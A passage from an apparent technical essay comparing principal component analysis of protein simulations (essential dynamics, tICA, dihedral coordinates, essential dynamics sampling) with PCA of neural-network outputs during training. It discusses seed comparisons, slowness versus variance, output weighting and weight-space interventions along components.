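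The test of the number of inputs did not use independent sets either, because each larger set contained all the sequences in the smaller ones. Some agreement was therefore guaranteed. Comparing two separate sets of 256 sequences would have tested whether the result depended on the particular sequences.

Carroll and colleagues do not report RMSIP or any other numerical overlap between essential subspaces, including those from different seeds, architectures, input sets or checkpoint schedules. Comparing architectures or checkpoint schedules would need no further training. All four architectures have the same output coordinates on the same sequences, as do the linear and logarithmic schedules, so RMSIP would measure how far their components differ.

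The forms that Hoogland and colleagues reported have also not been tested again with another seed. Mao and colleagues found broader evidence of repetition. Their image classifiers followed a shared manifold despite different initial weights, although the analysis used a method related to PCA rather than PCA itself.

The PolyPythias runs would allow a direct test for language models. Counting the original run, each model size covered has ten seeds, which make 45 pairs. An analyst could run all ten models on the same texts, remove the arbitrary shift from the logits and calculate RMSIP for each pair. Two model sizes could then be compared by dividing the overlap between them by the typical overlap between seeds of the same size. This adapts the correction from the peptide study, which used two halves of a run instead of separate seeds.

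## Large variance, slow change and functional importance

A component can recur in every simulation and still have little to do with the protein's function. The word "essential" implies importance for function, and Hayward and de Groot add that the largest motions are usually also the slowest. The name therefore treats large amplitude, slow change and functional importance as one property, but PCA measures only amplitude.

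A protein's largest motions tend to be its slowest because, as in normal mode analysis, slower vibrations have larger amplitudes. But proteins also cross energy barriers and move against the resistance of the surrounding water, and then the largest motions may not be the slowest. Parts of a protein can also be important to its function without making large, slow motions. In the 1993 simulation of lysozyme in water, for example, the two amino acids that carry out the enzyme's reaction stayed rigid.

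### A large fast coordinate and a small slow one

Suppose a system at equilibrium has two independent coordinates, x and y, each with mean zero. x has a variance of 9, and its correlation with its own value a time τ later is 0.1. y has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with its own value over the same time. PCA ranks x first because it accounts for 90% of the total variance.

Time-lagged independent component analysis (tICA) looks for the combination of coordinates that correlates most strongly with its own later value. It uses the ordinary covariance matrix, written C(0), and a lagged covariance matrix C(τ) with entries

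cᵢⱼ(τ) = ⟨rᵢ(t) rⱼ(t + τ)⟩

where rᵢ is coordinate i with its mean subtracted. The components u solve

C(τ)u = λC(0)u

and λ is the correlation between a component's score and the same score a time τ later. If the correlation decays exponentially, the system forgets its position along the component over a time of about −τ/ln λ.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 1 |
| Lagged covariance | 0.9 | 0.9 |
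| λ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Relaxation time | 0.43τ | 9.5τ |
| Rank in PCA | 1 | 2 |
| Rank in tICA | 2 | 1 |

The lagged covariances of x and y are equal because the larger variance of x offsets the faster decay of its correlations. Dividing each lagged covariance by the variance gives the autocorrelation, which is higher for y.

The division also makes tICA independent of the units. If the analyst measures y in units a tenth as large, its variance becomes 100 and PCA ranks it first, but its λ is still 0.9.

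Neither method uses any information about function. If the system's function depended on a third coordinate with a variance of 0.01 and almost no memory, both methods would rank it last.

### Why protein researchers adopted tICA

Engineers had used techniques similar to tICA to separate mixed signals since the 1990s. Naritomi and Fuchigami brought tICA to protein simulation in 2011, in a study of a bacterial transport protein whose two domains move relative to each other. Their follow-up, *Slow dynamics of a protein backbone in molecular dynamics simulation* (2013), analysed a one-microsecond simulation of the same protein. Some of the slow components were domain motions, but others were local backbone movements.

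Interest grew because of Markov state models. To build one, a researcher divides a molecule's shapes into many small states and estimates the probability of each jump between them. The model can combine thousands of short simulations to describe processes that take much longer than any of them. But if one state contains shapes from both sides of a slow transition, the model can't describe that transition.

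In *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction* (2013), Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues compared PCA and tICA as ways to define the states of a Markov model. They relied on the mathematical result that, apart from sampling error, such a model can only underestimate the slowest relaxation time, so the method that gives the longest time is the best.

One test molecule was a short peptide with a fluorescent dye attached. Its largest motion brought the dye and the amino acid tryptophan together or apart. The open shapes were rare and short-lived, so this motion was fast. In the slowest process, the dye and tryptophan switched which one lay on top of the other, which took about 27 nanoseconds and involved little movement. Models built on one or four principal components did not capture this process, but a single tICA component was enough to capture it.

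The other test used KID, a disordered chain of 30 amino acids, and 7,706 simulations of 24 nanoseconds each.

| Coordinates used to define the states | Slowest relaxation time found |
|---|---|
| 1 principal component | below 20 ns |
| 10 principal components | below 50 ns |
| All distances between α-carbons | below 100 ns |
| Distance between whole superposed structures | about 170 ns |
| 10 tICA components | about 220 ns |

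The slowest process was the opening and closing of a hinge between two parts of the chain. PCA did worse than using all the distances without reduction, because the largest motions in KID are fast and make up most of the leading components.

Schwantes and Pande (2013), in *Improvements in Markov State Model Construction Reveal Many Non-Native Interactions*, used tICA on simulations of a small folding protein, NTL9. Their model improved on earlier ones and revealed many slow processes among compact but wrongly folded shapes. These processes help explain folding, but they are not part of the folded protein's function in the cell, so neither slowness nor large amplitude guarantees that a motion is functional.

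tICA is now a standard tool. *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) describes it as the central method for preparing data for a Markov state model.

### Slowness in a training run

Ranking a network's output changes by slowness would be useful, but tICA assumes a system at equilibrium whose motion is reversible, so that it goes from A to B as often as from B to A. *Deflation reveals dynamical structure in nondominant reaction coordinates* (2019) describes tICA as the best linear description of the slow motion, provided that the motion is reversible. In a finite protein simulation, analysts enforce reversibility by averaging C(τ) with its transpose. In a training run, the same step would treat forgetting as equally common as learning.

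If an output rises at a constant speed throughout training, it isn't relaxing towards anything, but the formula still gives a relaxation time. With a lag of 1% of the run, λ is about 0.98 and the estimated relaxation time is about half the run. If training continues at the same speed for twice as long, the estimate doubles too, because it depends on the length of the run.

The shortage of checkpoints is an even greater problem, because a single run from Carroll and colleagues has far fewer checkpoints than outputs. If the checkpoints are linearly independent, then for every time course that sums to zero, some combination of the outputs follows it exactly. tICA would therefore return a slow, smooth wave regardless of what the network had learned. An analyst can prevent this by keeping only a few principal components before running tICA, but this may discard a slow change with a small variance.

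The method is better suited to fluctuations late in training, when the outputs have nearly settled and the analyst can subtract the remaining drift. Even then, slow outputs may not matter. In the small regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, 72 of the 80 outputs per sequence were unused, so they could drift slowly and far without affecting any prediction.

### Angles instead of positions

The results of PCA depend on the choice of coordinates as well as the motion. Mu, Nguyen and Stock showed this in 2005 with pentaalanine, a chain of five amino acids that repeatedly folds and unfolds. PCA of the atomic positions gave a smooth energy landscape, a map of how often the molecule takes each shape. Altis (2008) explains in *Modeling the Free Energy Landscape of Biomolecules* that the smoothness was an artefact. A chain this flexible has no fixed shape to align, so some of its overall rotation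 stays in the data and blurs the changes of shape.

Mu and colleagues used dihedral angles instead, which describe rotation about the bonds of the backbone and do not change when the whole molecule turns. Angles bring a problem of their own: 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, yet their average is 0°, which points the opposite way. The solution is to replace each angle αₙ with two coordinates:

q₂ₙ₋₁ = cos αₙ, q₂ₙ = sin αₙ

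Here 179° and −179° become neighbouring points on a circle. PCA of these coordinates revealed a rugged landscape with many separate energy minima.

A critic argued in a published comment on their paper that the ruggedness might itself be an artefact, because the squares of each angle's sine and cosine must add up to 1 and ignoring this constraint can create false minima and barriers. Altis attributes the distortions in the critic's example to insufficient sampling and shows that the new coordinates represent the original distribution of angles exactly. Atomic positions did not show the true landscape in a 100-nanosecond simulation of pentaalanine or an 800-nanosecond simulation of a seven-unit chain, but for a chain of three amino acids, positions and angles gave equivalent results.

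Angles are not always better for PCA. Hayward and de Groot point out that a small change in one central angle can swing two domains relative to each other. If an atom is 3 nanometres from the axis, a 5° turn moves it about 0.26 nanometres but hardly changes the angle's sine and cosine. PCA of angles could easily overlook this motion, which may be the one that matters for function.

Researchers also use prior knowledge to decide what to leave out of the analysis. *Confinement effects on protein stability in a freezing water environment* (2026) applies dihedral PCA to yeast frataxin, a protein with a disordered tail, and excludes the first 19 amino acids because their random fluctuations would exaggerate how much the protein's shape varies. The researchers judged the tail's variance irrelevant before running PCA, even though that variance is real.

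For a language model, using log-probabilities instead of probabilities can reverse a ranking in the same way. If training raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and another's from 0.5 to 0.9, the second token has the larger change in probability but the smaller change in log-probability.

| | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.4 |
| Change in log-probability | 4.6 | 0.59 |

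PCA of log-probabilities gives the rare token far more weight than PCA of probabilities, which gives it almost none. The better choice depends on whether the analyst cares about rare events or the model's most likely predictions.

### Fast motion in the leading components

Leaving out coordinates can also mix fast and slow motion in the same component. Lange and Grubmüller measured the frequencies of crambin's motion along each component. When they used only the α-carbons, PC1 contained similar amounts of slow motion, below 5 cycles per picosecond, and fast motion, at around 20. When they included all atoms except hydrogen, it contained only the slow motion.

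The α-carbons are enough to find the main directions of a protein's motion, as the lysozyme study showed, but not to isolate its slow part. For example, suppose a large slow motion s and a small fast motion f combine in two coordinates, s + f and s − f. PCA of both coordinates recovers s as PC1 and f as PC2. If the analyst keeps only s + f, no calculation on the covariance matrix can separate the two motions.

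Neural network studies leave out many more coordinates. Hoogland and colleagues kept one of their language model's 5,000 logits at each position. The other logits would have helped to separate gradual learning from fast fluctuations, so a score may combine the two.

Components from a short simulation can describe a protein's motion well over much longer times. For T4 lysozyme, Lange and Grubmüller found that 30 components from 5 nanoseconds of simulation reproduced the structures in a 200-nanosecond simulation to within about 0.1 nanometres on average, although those structures differed from each other by up to 0.67 nanometres. With only five components, the error could reach 0.4 nanometres.

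Their proposed explanation is that a short simulation samples the fast directions thoroughly. Once the fast subspace is known, the slow motions must lie in the directions perpendicular to it, even if the simulation has barely explored them. This reasoning does not apply to a training run with fewer checkpoints than outputs, because the run has not sampled most of the low-variance directions.

### Output scale and token frequency

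The total variance of an output vector is the sum of the variances of its coordinates, so a change in behaviour contributes more variance if it is large or affects many of the chosen outputs. Suppose a network learns a habit that changes 5,000 outputs by 1 unit each, and a rare skill that changes 10 outputs by 3 units each. The squared lengths of these changes are 5,000 and 90. If both follow the same learning curve, the habit contributes about 56 times as much variance, although the skill has a larger effect on each output it changes.

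A skill may also be missing from the data. If it matters at one position in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 positions has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

How often each pattern occurs in text may partly explain the results for the small language model. The form that seemed to encode word boundaries, which are very common in ordinary text, pointed almost entirely along PC1. The form related to repeated token pairs, which are less common, lay mostly along PC2 and PC3. The scale of the logits could also have contributed, since the analysis gives a large logit change the same weight whether or not it alters the probabilities much.

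An analysis that uses only ordinary inputs can also miss some changes. Hoogland and colleagues' regression model lost accuracy on unusually large inputs late in training, but Carroll and colleagues note that its behaviour on typical sequences stayed roughly stable at the time, so output vectors from those sequences would barely move. Carroll and colleagues' own analysis avoids one form of imbalance, because each of the 16 prediction positions appears exactly 512 times. Position frequency therefore cannot explain their finding that PC3 depends mainly on the first two predictions.

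An analyst can correct an imbalance by multiplying output j by √wⱼ before running PCA, which multiplies its variance by wⱼ. A weight of about 56 on the ten outputs in the example would make the skill count as much as the habit. Using the same number of test inputs for each skill has a similar effect, but does not correct differences in scale.

Another option is to divide every output by its standard deviation. For the two coordinates at the start of this section, this would make both variances 1, and PCA could no longer rank them. In a network it would also amplify outputs that contain only noise. Any choice of weights involves a judgment about which outputs matter, and that judgment cannot be derived from the covariance matrix.

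### Pushing a protein along its components

A direct way to test a component is to move the system along it. Amadei, Linssen and colleagues (1996) did this with HPr, a bacterial protein that passes on phosphate groups, in *An efficient method for sampling the essential subspace of proteins*. Their method, essential dynamics sampling, forces a simulated protein to move along some of its leading components while still simulating all of its atoms.

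Including every atom matters because a component describes motion along a straight line, while parts of a protein often rotate. If an atom at the end of a bond of length 1 moves 0.5 in a straight line perpendicular to the bond, instead of rotating, the bond stretches by 12%. In a full simulation, the other atoms can adjust and keep the bonds close to their normal lengths.

The forced simulation covered more of the essential subspace than a comparable ordinary one. Amadei and colleagues checked many geometrical properties of the resulting structures and found them physically allowed. This is good evidence that the components lead to shapes the protein can take, since a push in an arbitrary direction could easily strain bonds or make atoms collide. It is weaker evidence that the components matter for function, because a protein may be able to make a movement it never uses.

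Conformational flooding, a related technique, adds energy to the regions the protein has already visited, which drives it elsewhere. Hayward and de Groot report that methods of this type can make sampling up to ten times as efficient if an ordinary simulation has already given a reasonable estimate of the components.

### Pushing a network along an output component

The simplest intervention on a network's outputs is arithmetic. Let a be a checkpoint's output vector, y the correct answers and v a component of length 1. Moving the outputs a distance ε along v changes the squared error by

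2ε v · (a − y) + ε²

This calculation shows whether a small movement along v would improve the predictions, so it measures usefulness rather than variance. It doesn't show whether any setting of the weights could produce those outputs, or what would happen on other inputs. Similarly, moving a protein's atoms on paper without calculating the forces doesn't show whether the protein could adopt the new structure.

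A real intervention has to change the weights. Let J be the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. The smallest weight change that moves the outputs by εv is, to a first approximation,

δw = εJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹v

For the regression models of Carroll and colleagues, JJᵀ has 8,192 rows and columns, which is manageable. The squared length of the weight change is ε²vᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹v, so the same matrix determines how large a weight change is needed to move the network in each direction. The formula fails if JJᵀ has no inverse, as in the smaller regression model of Hoogland and colleagues. That model has 51,717 weights and 81,920 recorded outputs, so at any checkpoint there are at least 30,203 independent output directions in which no small weight change can move it.

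The experimenter would then need checks like the geometrical ones on HPr. The edited network should show the intended change on new inputs of the same kind, and its loss on unrelated inputs should stay low. A push of the same size along a low-variance component would serve as a control.

To imitate essential dynamics sampling more closely, the experimenter could keep training the network with an extra term in the loss:

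μ(v · (a − ā) − s)²

Here ā is the mean output vector from the original PCA, s is a target score and μ sets the strength of the push. Raising s slowly would move the network along the component while ordinary training adjusted everything else.

The interpretations in the transformer studies described so far are based on observation. The work on modular arithmetic comes closer to an intervention, because it rebuilt an accurate network from a few weight components. This shows that the components are jointly sufficient, but not what happens when one of them changes.

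Transient ridge would be a good test case. An experimenter could retrain the network with 64 tasks and use the extra term to stop its PC2 score from moving towards ridge regression. If the network memorised its tasks as quickly as before, the move towards ridge regression would be unnecessary. If it memorised them more slowly, or never did, that move might help it learn, although the restriction could also interfere with training. Blocking PC3 in another run would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would also have to track the loss on new tasks, because the restriction covers only 512 sequences and the network could still approach ridge regression on all the others.
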